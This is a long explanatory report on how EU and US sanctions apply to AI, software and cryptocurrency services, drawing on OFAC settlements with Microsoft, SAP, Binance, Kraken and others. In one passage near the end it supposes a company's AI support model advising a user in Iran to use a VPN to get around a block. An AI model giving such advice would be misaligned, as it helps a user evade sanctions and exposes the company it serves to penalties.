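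The EU makes nearly the same distinction. A European company may serve a Russian company's German subsidiary but not its German branch, because a branch is legally part of the Russian company. The subsidiary still may not receive services that are really for the parent. In the Commission's example, legal advice on leasing cars for local staff mostly benefits the subsidiary, but advice on a new worldwide corporate structure probably benefits the parent too.

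The test is harder to apply to a hosted model because one account can serve both purposes. The German subsidiary might ask a chatbot to draft a reply to its landlord and then to translate a machine manual for the factory in Russia. A lawyer knows what her client has asked for, but an AI provider knows this only if it reads the prompts, and even then a manual does not always indicate where its readers work.

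Under Article 10 of the EU's Regulation 833/2014, a provider is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. OFAC applies strict liability, so this defense is not available under its sanctions. A European provider should still check addresses, billing details and company registrations, because a customer's Russian tax number gives it reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

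Article 5n applies mostly to companies established in the EU and to EU citizens wherever they work. The regulation also covers other companies for business they do partly in the EU. An American provider that answers a Russian company's prompts from a data center in Ireland could therefore fall under the EU ban on AI services, even if American law allows the sale.

### Exemptions and national permits

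Several of Article 5n's automatic exemptions do not apply to AI. During a flood, for example, a European company may send satellite images to a Russian region without a permit, because the article exempts space-based services in natural disasters. But the company needs a permit to let the region's officials use an AI model to analyze the images.

National authorities may permit AI and computing services for purposes such as humanitarian work, civil nuclear safety, and critical infrastructure that protects health. They may also permit them for users such as European embassies, civil society groups that promote democracy or human rights in Russia, and Russian companies owned or controlled from the EU or a partner country such as the United States. The American drug maker's Moscow office needs no permission from OFAC for its cloud accounting, but it would need a European government's permission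 to use a European chatbot.

Another ground for a permit covers services that Russian nationals strictly need to contribute to international open-source projects. The ban does not apply to private individuals, so this permit must be meant for when a Russian employer or university holds the account. Open-source projects depend on each other's code, and the Council presumably did not want maintainers in Europe to lose fixes from Russian programmers.

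The EU has no equivalent of OFAC's general licenses. The Commission says that Regulation 833/2014 does not provide for authorizations covering a whole sector or activity. It cites a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about an Iranian bank, that national authorities must decide each application individually. An authority can cover similar services to one Russian client with a single permit, but it cannot authorize all tutoring apps to serve all Russian schools. Only the Council can create such an exemption, by amending the regulation.

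A permit is also valid only in the country that issued it. If a French AI company serves a Russian human rights group both from France and through an Irish subsidiary, it needs a permit in each country. Few providers would apply twice for a customer that pays a few hundred euros a year, so the permit system will probably work as a ban for small charities.

### Later changes

The EU has added to Article 5n since then but has not changed the AI and computing bans. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) banned managed security services, in which an outside firm runs a client's cyber defenses, from May 25, 2026. In July the twenty-first package, whose legal acts are listed in Global Sanctions' *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026), made a small exception for travel reservation systems. *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) also gave national authorities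 until the end of 2027, a year longer than before, to permit banned services that a company needs to leave Russia.

In October the EU expanded its sanctions list rather than its bans on services. Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026) reports about 1,600 new listings, more than half of them tied to ballistic missile production. In November the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced another package. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026), it would widen the ban on energy services so that no European company could help Russia build, operate or repair its energy infrastructure.

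Britain has barred IT consultancy and design work for Russian customers, including individuals who live in Russia, since December 2022. It extended the ban to enterprise and industrial design software in April 2025.

The main weakness of naming services one at a time is that new services remain lawful until they are added. Hosted AI models remained lawful to sell to Russian companies under Article 5n for three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The benefit was that Europeans did not have to ask permission for every harmless online service in the meantime.

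### What Russian companies can still use

The best-documented effect of these bans is on ordinary software. In March 2024 the Russian reseller Softline reported that Microsoft would suspend more than 50 cloud products for Russian organizations on March 20, the EU's deadline for ending old contracts for enterprise and design software. A large provider with a great deal to lose can comply quickly, and remotely, because the software runs on its own servers. The report is weaker evidence about small providers, or about customers who bought through a company in another country.

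Penalties will be slow to show how well the bans work. Congress extended the time limit for sanctions cases from five years to ten in April 2024, so OFAC can penalize a sale made in the first week of the IT services ban until 2034. If no penalties were published in a ban's first two years, companies might have obeyed it, investigators might not have found the violations, or the cases might still be under way.

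Each EU member state enforces the ban itself. A 2024 directive requires them to criminalize serious sanctions violations, but lets them exempt violations worth less than €10,000 from this requirement, counting linked transactions together. A chatbot subscription at €20 a month would take more than 40 years to reach that sum. Prosecutors are much more likely to pursue a company that rented a large cluster of chips to a Russian buyer, and such a rental would also matter more to Russia's military.

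Most ways around the bans leave little evidence that outsiders can count. VPNs hide customers in Russia as they do in Iran, employees can use private accounts, and a subsidiary in Dubai can share its login with staff in Moscow. European rules allow private individuals to use hosted models, so some of this use is not leakage, and a count of Russian internet addresses would include these lawful users.

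Russian companies can also do without Western hosted models. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, disclosed in February 2025 that it had built YandexGPT 5 Pro starting from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. That was nine months before the European ban on AI services took effect. A company with enough chips of its own can run such a model without any foreign provider. The European ban on renting out chips may therefore hurt Russian AI developers more than the ban on hosted models, although they can still look for chips to rent in countries without such a ban.

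## Sanctions penalties against software and online-service companies

OFAC publishes a release with each penalty, explaining what the company did and how OFAC set the amount. OFAC does not appear to have penalized a provider of hosted AI, so the closest precedents are cases against companies that sell software or other services online. The table lists five of these cases. OFAC counts "apparent violations" because the companies settled without a court finding that they had broken the law.

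| Company | Settlement | Period of the conduct | Apparent violations | Value of the transactions | Settlement amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July 2020 | 2011–2018 | Not published | $269,000 | $134,523 |
| SAP | April 2021 | 2013–2018 | 190 | $3.69 million | $2.13 million |
| Tango Card | September 2022 | 2016–2021 | 27,720 | $387,000 | $116,049 |
| Microsoft | April 2023 | 2012–2019 | 1,339 | $12.1 million | $2.98 million |
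| TradeStation | March 2026 | 2021–2022 | 481 | $4.44 million | $1.11 million |

### Resellers and disguised buyers

Of Microsoft's 1,339 apparent violations, 1,252 fell under the sanctions related to Ukraine and Russia, and the rest involved Cuba, Iran and Syria. Most came from sales to Russian customers, many through resellers. In the reseller sales, Microsoft's Russian subsidiary found customers and negotiated bulk deals, a reseller signed the contract with the customer, and Microsoft's Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year. Microsoft often lacked complete or accurate information about who ended up with the software (OFAC, 2023). More than 100 blocked persons, including major Russian companies, benefited.

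Some Microsoft employees in Russia also appear to have evaded the company's checks. OFAC sanctioned Stroygazmontazh, a Russian oil and gas company, in 2014. After Microsoft's screening rejected a Stroygazmontazh subsidiary as a customer, employees arranged the orders under a pseudonym.

Microsoft's sales through resellers still fell under the ban because customers had to activate the software with a key and could later download updates, both partly through servers in the United States. When a Russian reseller bought software from Ireland and sold it to a blocked company, Microsoft was therefore providing that company with a service from the United States. Activation and updates also let Microsoft cut these customers off once it found them, by closing their accounts and deactivating their keys.

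SAP, a German company, sells software for running businesses. OFAC (2021) counted 13 sales of licenses, 169 of maintenance and updates, and eight of cloud subscriptions that benefited users in Iran. Resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold the licenses and maintenance to companies that SAP called "pass-through entities", which supplied the Iranian users. Some SAP managers knew this, and staff once traveled to Iran to secure sales. Between 2011 and 2016, whistleblowers told SAP about Iranian front companies, but SAP did not adequately investigate their claims.

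Two of SAP's American subsidiaries sold cloud subscriptions to customers outside Iran, who gave access to people in Iran without needing front companies. SAP had been buying cloud companies since 2011, and its own reviews found that some had no sanctions controls. It still let them run as separate businesses, overseen by an American compliance team without enough staff or authority. An AI company that sells team accounts would face the same problem if a customer in Dubai added colleagues in Tehran.

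In the most recent case, Extreme Networks, a North Carolina company that sells networking equipment and services, agreed to pay $1,529,685 for nine apparent violations between September 2018 and March 2022, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog. In 2018, Extreme's Russian subsidiary had bought a set of customer contracts from another firm, including one with a sanctioned customer, a missile manufacturer mostly owned by a sanctioned state company. Nine later orders for this manufacturer named a different firm as the end user. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. Appel's *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (2026) puts the combined penalties at more than $2.5 million.

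### Data the companies already had

In many cases the company had information that would have revealed the customer's location or identity but did not use it. Amazon's screening did not flag an order to "Yalta, Krimea", according to OFAC (2020), because it recognized neither the city nor the alternative spelling of Crimea. It also let through orders to Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred instances it missed people on the sanctions list whose names and addresses were spelled correctly.

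Microsoft's screening did not compare names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters with OFAC's sanctions list, though customers in Russia and China often gave their names that way. It also missed unlisted companies owned by blocked persons, and Microsoft did not always recheck existing customers when OFAC added names.

Tango Card sends electronic gift cards for businesses that want to reward employees or customers. It screened the businesses but not the people who received the cards. OFAC (2022) found that it had sent 27,720 cards to people whose email or internet addresses pointed to Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea or Crimea. Tango Card already used location tools to look for fraud. It could have searched its database for email addresses ending in .ir, Iran's country code, in minutes, but it looked only after a client noticed such addresses among the client's recipients in February 2021.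 According to Compliance Week, another reward-card company, daVinci Payments, reached a settlement for 12,391 apparent violations that also resulted from flawed location checks.

SAP's internal audits in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that it did not check the IP addresses of people downloading its software. The American company that delivered the downloads already had a tool for this, but SAP did not start using location screening until 2015.

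TradeStation, an online brokerage, blocked sanctioned places, but both of its location blocks stopped working. An employee switched off the first for a software update in 2021 and left it off for about a year, according to Paul Hastings' *OFAC Settlement Highlights Importance of Testing and Auditing Sanctions Compliance Controls*. Other new software had accidentally disabled the second, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Settles Violations of Sanctions Involving Prohibited Securities Trading*. TradeStation had also stopped testing the controls because its internet and cloud providers blocked the test connections before they reached its systems. Customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades in the meantime.

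All of these companies reported themselves. Microsoft discovered its violations in a review of past business it began on its own initiative, and more than 20 Russian-speaking lawyers later helped analyze the correspondence. Amazon investigated without receiving a subpoena.

Afterwards, Microsoft began to screen customers continuously, rather than only when they bought something, and set up a team that can research names in 16 foreign languages. Amazon automated updates to its record of internet addresses in sanctioned places, and Tango Card now runs monthly searches for recipients in those places. SAP blocked downloads from embargoed countries and dismissed five employees. It also spent more than $27 million on its compliance programs, according to BCLP's *SAP Enforcement Action Underscores Importance of Ensuring Compliance Programs Address Considerations*. That is more than 12 times what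 it paid to settle with OFAC.

### How OFAC and BIS divided the same conduct

Microsoft and SAP each settled with BIS on the same day as with OFAC. OFAC's case against Microsoft covered license sales, activations and related services, while BIS penalized a much smaller set of software sales. Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023) describes seven occasions in 2016 and 2017 when employees of Microsoft Russia caused Microsoft Ireland to sell software licenses to two Russian organizations on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license to receive items under the EAR.

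BIS set its penalty at $624,013 and credited Microsoft $276,382 of that because of the OFAC settlement. Microsoft admitted the conduct BIS described, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023).

When a user in Iran downloaded an SAP program or patch from an American server, the user received an item, so the EAR applied. OFAC's ban on supplying Iran also applied. Constantine Cannon (2021) distinguishes these downloads from the access that SAP gave Iranian users to cloud services in the United States. The cloud users did not need a copy of the program, so under BIS's guidance on hosted software their access would be hard to treat as an export, but OFAC could treat it like any other service. A hosted AI model is much more like SAP's eight cloud sales than like the other 182 transactions.

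SAP agreed to pay BIS $3.29 million and complete three audits over three years, according to BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). It also paid the Justice Department $5.14 million under a non-prosecution agreement. OFAC treated its own $2.13 million settlement as satisfied by those payments, so SAP paid about $8.4 million in total, although the three settlements add up to $10.6 million.

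### How OFAC calculates a penalty

OFAC first sets a base penalty under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (appendix A to part 501 of its regulations). The base depends on whether the company reported the violations voluntarily and whether OFAC considers the case "egregious". OFAC judges egregiousness mainly by whether the company was willful or reckless, what it knew, and how much it harmed the aims of the sanctions. OFAC moved its penalty procedures to a new part of its regulations in September 2026, but Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026) notes that the guidelines and the amounts stayed the same.

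If a case is not egregious and the company disclosed it, the base is half the value of each transaction, up to $188,850 per violation. If the company did not disclose it, OFAC uses a schedule:

- $1,000 for a transaction worth less than $1,000;
- $10,000 for one worth at least $1,000 but less than $10,000;
- $25,000 for one worth at least $10,000 but less than $25,000;
- $50,000 for one worth at least $25,000 but less than $50,000;
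- larger amounts in further steps, up to the statutory maximum for transactions of $200,000 or more.

In an egregious case, the base penalty is half the statutory maximum if the company disclosed the violations, and can be the full maximum if it did not. The statutory maximum is usually $377,700 per violation.

Suppose an AI company has 10,000 customers in Iran who each paid $20 for a one-month subscription, and OFAC counts each payment as one violation.

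| | The company disclosed it | The company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Egregious | $1.89 billion | Up to $3.78 billion |

With disclosure, the penalty is half of the $200,000 the customers paid, or $100,000. Without disclosure, the schedule sets a penalty of $1,000 for each of the 10,000 payments of $20, or $10 million in total.

The value-based figure is half the price of the service, so it stays small for a cheap service even with thousands of customers. Tango Card's cards averaged about $14 each, so its base penalty was $193,414, although the statutory maximum was $9.17 billion. If it had not disclosed the violations, the schedule would have given a base of about $27.7 million, ignoring the separate rules for Cuba. Amazon's base was $134,523, and its statutory maximum was $1.04 billion.

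Under the schedule, the sports school IMG Academy faced a base penalty of $1.72 million for 89 violations it had not disclosed, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026). That is nearly nine times Tango Card's base penalty for 27,720 violations, though part of the difference is that school fees cost far more than gift cards.

The guidelines allow OFAC to use a service's market value, or the benefit to the sanctioned party, when it cannot otherwise establish a transaction's value. OFAC could therefore assign a value to a free chatbot account, perhaps by comparing it with the paid plan, so a penalty based on half the transaction's value would not have to be zero.

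Disclosure also makes OFAC's method of counting transactions less important. If the 10,000 customers each subscribed for a year, they would have paid $2.4 million in total, and the base penalty after disclosure would be $1.2 million whether OFAC counted customers, monthly payments or prompts. Without disclosure, the base penalty would be $10 million if OFAC counted each customer once and $120 million if it counted each monthly payment.

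OFAC then adjusts the base penalty for aggravating and mitigating factors. TradeStation and Microsoft paid half of their base penalties, Tango Card paid 60 percent and Amazon paid the full amount. SAP paid about 62 percent more than its base penalty. One aggravating factor was that it had ignored audit findings for at least eight years.

Whether OFAC classifies a case as egregious matters much more than these adjustments and is hard to predict. OFAC found that both Microsoft and SAP had shown reckless disregard for sanctions, but classified both cases as non-egregious. It treated Extreme Networks' conduct as egregious. Mr. Sanctions' *AI Corner* (2026) gives the base penalty in that case as $1,699,650, which is nine times $188,850. OFAC then reduced the base penalty by 10 percent.

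This formula gives a penalty that a company can pay when there are nine orders, but $1.89 billion when there are 10,000 small accounts. OFAC would presumably settle for far less, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of that when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

The price of a subscription is also a poor measure of the harm an AI provider has done, because an account that helps a missile engineer costs the same $20 as one that writes birthday poems. OFAC can raise the penalty when a violation harms the aims of the sanctions, but to judge that harm it would need to know what the customer asked for. In TradeStation's case, the transaction value reflected the securities that customers traded, not just the fees they paid. Cryptocurrency companies also handle sums much larger than their fees. Exodus, which makes wallet software, settled for $3.1 million in December 2025, according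 to DLA Piper (2026).

### What the settlements can show about leakage

Leakage is the share of barred customers who tried to buy and got through. A settlement gives a minimum for the number who got through at one company and usually no information about the number who tried. Microsoft's barred sales came to about 0.002 percent of its revenue over the same years, which exceeded $600 billion. That percentage does not show how well Microsoft complied, because its settlement does not include how much sanctioned customers tried to buy.

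The cases are also few, and they are not a random sample. OFAC lists 16 enforcement actions for 2020. In 2025 it settled 11 cases and issued three penalty notices, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. These totals cover every industry, including banks and freight companies.

Companies appear in this record because they disclosed violations or because investigators found them. A company that never searched its database for Iranian addresses has nothing to disclose, though it may have had more Iranian customers than Tango Card did. The discount for disclosure encourages companies to report violations they have found, but it gives them less reason to look for violations, especially if they think OFAC is unlikely to find them.

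The size of a case depends heavily on what an agency counts. OFAC counted 190 sales by SAP. In the Justice Department's announcement, which Iran Watch reproduces, a prosecutor referred to thousands of export violations over six years. The department counted more than 20,000 releases of software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran, and about 2,360 Iranian users of SAP's cloud services. OFAC counted eight cloud sales, because one sale can give access to hundreds of people. OFAC's figures make SAP's leak a seventh the size of Microsoft's, which may well be wrong.

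The counts also mostly cover customers who did not hide their location. Tango Card identified recipients by their email and IP addresses, so its total leaves out anyone in Tehran who used a VPN and a Gmail address. Some of the people it counted may have been lawful recipients, such as an Iranian living in Toronto who had kept an old .ir address. The undercount is probably the larger error, because people who expect a company to refuse them have good reason to hide their location.

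The settlements show how long simple failures can last. Amazon's and Microsoft's violations each went on for almost seven years. Neither of TradeStation's two location blocks worked for nearly a year before it fixed them. An AI provider that relies on a location block should therefore test it from outside, with connections that appear to come from Iran or Crimea, and make sure the tests reach its systems.

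## Sanctions penalties against cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange is a website where customers hold and trade bitcoin and similar assets. Between December 2020 and December 2025, OFAC settled with at least eight companies that ran exchanges or related services. These cases resemble hosted AI more closely than the software cases do. Customers open their accounts remotely, and many trade through programs that send orders all day, much as programs send prompts to an AI provider. Logins and orders usually leave an IP address in the exchange's logs, so the exchange tends to have evidence of location even if nobody checks it. Some customers also have a strong reason to hide their location, since an Iranian who is refused by foreign banks can still hold bitcoin.

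The comparison with exchanges probably overstates how well AI providers can enforce sanctions. US anti-money-laundering law requires exchanges to identify their customers, so an exchange may have a passport scan where a chatbot company has an email address. Trades also have a recorded price, which makes violations easier to count and value than those committed through prompts.

### Kraken checked location only at sign-up

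Kraken, an American exchange that opened to the public in 2013, screened customers when they joined and every day afterwards, according to OFAC (2022). It also reviewed internet addresses at sign-up to stop people in sanctioned places from opening accounts, but it did not block addresses in those places when customers returned to trade. The daily screening presumably compared names with sanctions lists, which can't show where a customer is that day.

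Between October 2015 and June 2019, Kraken processed 826 transactions, about four a week, worth $1,680,577 in total, for people who appeared to be in Iran at the time. These customers seem to have opened their accounts outside sanctioned places. Some may have been visiting Iran, and others may have lived there and hidden their location when they signed up. OFAC did not separate the two groups, and the ban covers both because either way the customer receives the service in Iran.

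Kraken reported the violations itself and paid $362,159, less than half of the $840,289 base penalty. It also agreed to spend $100,000 on sanctions controls. OFAC did not impose an outside monitor, but it faulted Kraken for ignoring addresses in its own records that pointed to Iran.

Kraken then began blocking sanctioned addresses automatically for existing accounts as well as new ones. It bought reports on who owns its corporate customers and software that traces payments on the blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers. It also started blocking accounts with cities and postal codes in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk.

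An AI provider could easily repeat Kraken's mistake with API keys, the long passwords that programs use to send prompts. A developer who signs up in Berlin passes the location check and gets a key that works from anywhere. Checking the IP address behind every request would add almost nothing to the cost of running the model. However, if the request comes from the developer's server, the check locates the server rather than the person who typed the prompt.

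### Binance's managers knew about barred users

Binance was founded in 2017 and was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by March 2018. It is a Cayman Islands company, so its liability under US sanctions depended largely on its American customers. Its software matched buy and sell orders by price and time alone, so a seller in Tehran could trade with a buyer in Texas, and Binance would have caused the American to violate US sanctions. Binance could have avoided this by removing either its American users or the users barred by sanctions, but OFAC (2023) found that it knowingly kept both.

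Binance's written rules were strict. From May 2018, customers had to declare that they were not on any sanctions list, and in October 2018 a new policy barred new users from Iran, Syria, North Korea and Cuba. The company also told a financial institution that it blocked internet addresses from sanctioned countries.

The chief compliance officer told colleagues that Binance still served Iranians but had to do so "non-openly". His deputy wrote that the chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, kept saying compliance was there "to make Binance APPEAR compliant". Customers who had stated that they lived in sanctioned places were still on the platform months after Binance set out to remove them. An engineer repeatedly warned the operations manager about such users.

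The controls also had a flaw that had little to do with bad faith. Someone who failed the identity check could return through a VPN and trade, and Binance let customers trade from an IP address in an embargoed country if their identity documents came from elsewhere. In both cases, a good result on one check overrode a bad result on the other. An AI provider would make the same error if it accepted a prompt from a Syrian IP address because the payment card was French.

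In September 2019 Binance opened a separate American exchange, which should have moved Americans off the main one. Binance kept its largest American traders on the main exchange because their orders made it easier for other users to find a buyer or seller, and managers encouraged American users to disguise their location.

OFAC counted 1,667,153 barred trades on Binance between August 2017 and October 2022, worth $706,068,127. Because OFAC classified the case as egregious and Binance had not disclosed the violations, the base penalty was the statutory maximum of $592 billion. Binance settled for $968,618,825, or about 0.16 percent of that maximum, and could satisfy $898,618,825 of the settlement by paying the Justice Department.

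The settlement was part of a $4.3 billion package in which Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023), $3.4 billion was for FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces the rules against money laundering. Zhao also pleaded guilty and agreed to a $50 million fine. This record is firmer than OFAC's usual list of apparent violations because Binance, in pleading guilty, agreed that the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* were true.

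The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to the court filing, Binance handled at least 1.1 million transactions involving customers in Iran, worth over $898 million. That dollar total for Iran alone is higher than OFAC's total for all sanctioned places combined, so the two agencies must have selected or valued the trades differently.

Binance also had to hire an independent monitor for five years. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2023), the monitor's mandate includes reviewing Binance's sanctions program. If Binance materially breaches the agreement, OFAC can seek a further penalty up to the statutory maximum. OFAC estimated Binance's operating income from the trades in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the original penalty was already thousands of times the profit.

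OFAC also gave a warning relevant to AI companies, which is that a company can't defend itself by pointing out that an algorithm carried out the barred transaction. Binance's software did not check which users were Iranian, and OFAC held the company responsible for using it.

### What the other exchanges did not look at

BitGo, a California company that manages digital wallets, logged its users' internet addresses for security but did not use them for sanctions compliance, according to OFAC (2020). Until April 2018, an individual could open an account with only a name and an email address. After that, BitGo also asked for a country but generally accepted whatever the customer answered. A typical chatbot has a similar sign-up form.

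Bittrex, an exchange near Seattle, hired an outside firm to screen its customers in February 2016. The firm checked transactions against OFAC's sanctions list and other lists, but did not check whether customers were in embargoed places. OFAC (2022) writes that Bittrex missed even customers who had Iranian passports or had said they were in Iran. Bittrex discovered the gap only after OFAC sent it a subpoena in October 2017. By then or soon after, 1,730 accounts had traded $263 million in violation of sanctions. OFAC and FinCEN penalized Bittrex at the same time, and FinCEN's acting director blamed years of failures in the company's controls against money laundering (quoted in U.S. Treasury, 2022).

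From May 2015, Poloniex, based in Boston, made the narrower mistake of checking the addresses of new customers but not those of existing customers. OFAC (2023) found that people who had earlier given an address in a sanctioned place could generally keep trading. An AI company that added a country check only for new customers would have the same problem with those who had already joined.

The BitPay case is the most useful precedent for AI providers that sell through other companies. BitPay, an Atlanta payment processor, lets shops accept cryptocurrency, converts it and passes the money on to them. It screened the shops carefully but not their customers, even when it had the customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. OFAC (2021) treated the 2,102 payments from buyers in places such as Iran and Crimea as BitPay's own violations. An AI provider that receives data about its business customers'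 users is in a similar position, although OFAC's guidance for cloud companies serving Iran might protect it there if the business customer's app is of a permitted kind.

BitPay's remedy was more graduated than most. It blocks IP addresses from several embargoed countries and checks the buyer details that shops pass on. Buyers paying an invoice of $3,000 or more must also provide photo identification and a selfie. An AI provider could similarly ask heavy users for proof of identity and light users for only an email address, but this would do little to stop a barred user who needs only a few answers.

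ShapeShift, which swapped one digital currency for another, had no sanctions compliance program until OFAC subpoenaed it. According to OFAC (2025), the company said that IP addresses were the only location data it collected, yet it did not screen them. ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland but run from Denver, and OFAC treated it as an American company. An AI start-up that registers abroad but keeps its managers in San Francisco would probably be treated the same way.

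### What each violation cost

The table uses OFAC's figures and leaves out penalties by other agencies.

| Company | Settlement | Apparent violations | Value of the transactions | Penalty | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | December 2020 | 183 | $9,128 | $98,830 | $540 |
| BitPay | February 2021 | 2,102 | $128,583 | $507,375 | $241 |
| Bittrex | October 2022 | 116,421 | $263.5 million | $24.3 million | $209 |
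| Kraken | November 2022 | 826 | $1.68 million | $362,159 | $438 |
| Poloniex | May 2023 | 65,942 | $15.3 million | $7.59 million | $115 |
| Binance | November 2023 | 1,667,153 | $706.1 million | $968.6 million | $581 |
| ShapeShift | September 2025 | 17,183 | $12.6 million | $750,000 | $44 |
| Exodus | December 2025 | 254 | Not published | $3.10 million | $12,218 |

OFAC's BitGo release lists the settlement as $98,830 in two places and $93,830 in another, which changes the penalty per violation by about $27. Kraken is the only company in the table that disclosed its violations voluntarily.

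Penalties per violation only loosely reflect how serious the conduct was. Binance deceived its bank and paid $581 per trade, while BitGo neglected a log file and paid $540. This is partly because OFAC's schedule assigns $1,000 to even the smallest undisclosed transaction. As a result, BitGo paid almost 11 times the amount its customers had moved, while Bittrex paid about 9 percent. An AI provider whose prompts cost a few cents each would be closer to BitGo's position than to Bittrex's. ShapeShift paid less than 2 percent of its base penalty, mainly because it had closed and had little money left.

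The Exodus case differs from the others because OFAC counted customer support conversations instead of trades. On 254 occasions, staff at Exodus, a Nebraska company that makes wallet software, helped users who said they were in Iran. On 12 of those occasions, they explained that an exchange blocked Iranians because of American law but still recommended VPNs. OFAC (2025) classified only these 12 replies as egregious, but they accounted for 95 percent of the base penalty. Exodus may spend $630,000 of the settlement on its own sanctions controls.

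Exodus's support staff recommended a VPN as part of their standard advice to everyone, and the settlement agreement with OFAC records that they did not fully recognize how sanctions applied to them. An AI company may well use its own model to answer support questions. If a user in Iran asked the model why the site refused her and it recommended a VPN, the company could be in the same position as Exodus.

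### Barred trades as a share of all trades

Cryptocurrency exchanges are one of the few industries in which anyone can compare prohibited use with total use, though only roughly. OFAC put trades between Americans and people in sanctioned places, worth $706 million, at less than 0.0028 percent of Binance's total trading volume over the period, which implies a total of more than $25 trillion.

OFAC also puts Binance's 2020 volume at $3.8 billion a day. At that rate, volume from August 2017 to October 2022 would total about $7.2 trillion, and the share would be 0.01 percent. OFAC's lower percentage is plausible because Binance grew a great deal after 2020, and the share is tiny either way.

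OFAC's percentage is tiny partly because it counts only trades that caused an American to violate sanctions, which an Iranian's trade with a Brazilian on Binance usually did not. The matching software ignored location, so the share of Iranians' trades that involved an American should have been close to Americans' share of all trading. If that share was one fifth, people in sanctioned places accounted for about five times as much of the trading as OFAC's percentage suggests, which would still be well under a tenth of a percent.

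ShapeShift is a better guide for hosted AI because it was the other party to every trade on its platform. It handled 20,000 transactions a day at its peak. At that rate, it would have handled about 13.4 million from December 10, 2016 to October 9, 2018, and the 17,183 barred transactions would be 0.13 percent of them. Most days were presumably below the peak, so the true share was higher. If the average day was half as busy as the peak, the share was 0.26 percent.

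The 50-fold gap between ShapeShift and Binance doesn't measure the difference in their controls, because one figure counts transactions and the other counts dollars. ShapeShift's share gives some idea of how common barred transactions are without screening, at least among customers who did not hide. For Bittrex and Poloniex, OFAC says only that barred transactions were a small percentage of the total.

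Barred accounts can be very active even when they make up a small share of an exchange's traffic. Bittrex's 1,730 barred accounts traded an average of about $152,000 each, and Poloniex's 232 barred customers averaged 284 transactions each. For a government worried about what one weapons engineer could learn from a model, the number of barred accounts and what each one does matter more than their percentage of traffic.

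### Before and after continuous screening

The Poloniex case has the most detail on how better controls reduced violations. The exchange began monitoring logins from sanctioned places in May 2015, contacted the account owners and closed some accounts. In June 2017 it began blocking IP addresses in those places, and that August it added controls for Crimea. OFAC found that the measures in place by late 2017 "began to substantially reduce the rate" of violations. Circle, which bought Poloniex in February 2018, cut the rate further by freezing accounts until customers had proved their identity and by screening for the names of Crimean towns.

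Some of Poloniex's violations nonetheless continued into 2019, mainly in a few accounts that people in Crimea had opened. Crimea, which is harder to screen for than a whole country, accounted for 87 percent of all the exchange's violations.

Bittrex seems to have improved faster. It began screening locations in October 2017, and nearly all its violations date from before the end of that year. OFAC says the new measures "substantially curtailed" the violations, but neither release gives a yearly count, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

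The bigger problem with this evidence is that OFAC and the exchanges identified barred customers by the same IP addresses that the new controls block. An exchange that refuses all Iranian addresses will record no more trades from them, whether its Iranian customers left or came back through a VPN. The drop is real for customers who did not hide their location, but it is unknown how much of the rest came from customers who did.

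### Where barred customers went

The Exodus case offers rare evidence of how users respond when a service blocks them. In April 2018 a partner exchange, which OFAC calls "Exchange A", announced that it would adjust its services by country to comply with American rules, and then began blocking Iranian IP addresses. Exodus's support staff soon received many questions from Iranians who could no longer trade. One staff member wrote that a few of his Iranian customers had regained access with a VPN. Exchange A would have counted them as customers lost in Iran and perhaps as new customers in another country.

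Others can move to a foreign exchange that doesn't try to comply. Binance was one for years, knowingly serving Iranians while some American exchanges were closing their accounts. Iran also has its own exchanges. In September 2026, OFAC sanctioned BitBank, which the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime* describes as a venture of the sanctioned Iranian financier Babak Zanjani. A month earlier, OFAC had targeted an exchange in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Treasury sanctions Iran-linked crypto network*.

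None of these documents includes a count of the customers who moved, so the size of the shift is a guess, but the incentives are fairly clear. Bitcoin is the same on every exchange, so a barred customer loses little by switching. Hosted models differ more in quality, so a user barred from the best one gets a worse model by moving to a foreign rival, though the gap shrinks as the rival improves.

Putting a foreign exchange on the sanctions list deters others from dealing with it, including banks and companies with American business. This can leave the exchange with few people to trade with, although it does not stop Iranians from using it. The same measure would do less harm to a foreign AI provider, because a chatbot can serve one customer without needing others.

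### Enforcement since 2025

Federal policy has become more lenient toward the industry. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to stop targeting exchanges for their customers' acts or for unwitting breaches of regulations. President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. The law firm Paul, Weiss counts about $940 million in federal and state penalties and seizures for money laundering and sanctions violations in 2025, down from $3.55 billion in 2024. TD Bank accounted for most of the 2024 total, so the drop is mostly unrelated to cryptocurrency.

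OFAC kept settling cases, including those against ShapeShift and Exodus, but the violations in both had ended almost seven years before the settlement. No case in the table concerns conduct after October 2022. OFAC does not appear to have settled with a cryptocurrency exchange in 2026, although it penalized the online broker TradeStation in March.

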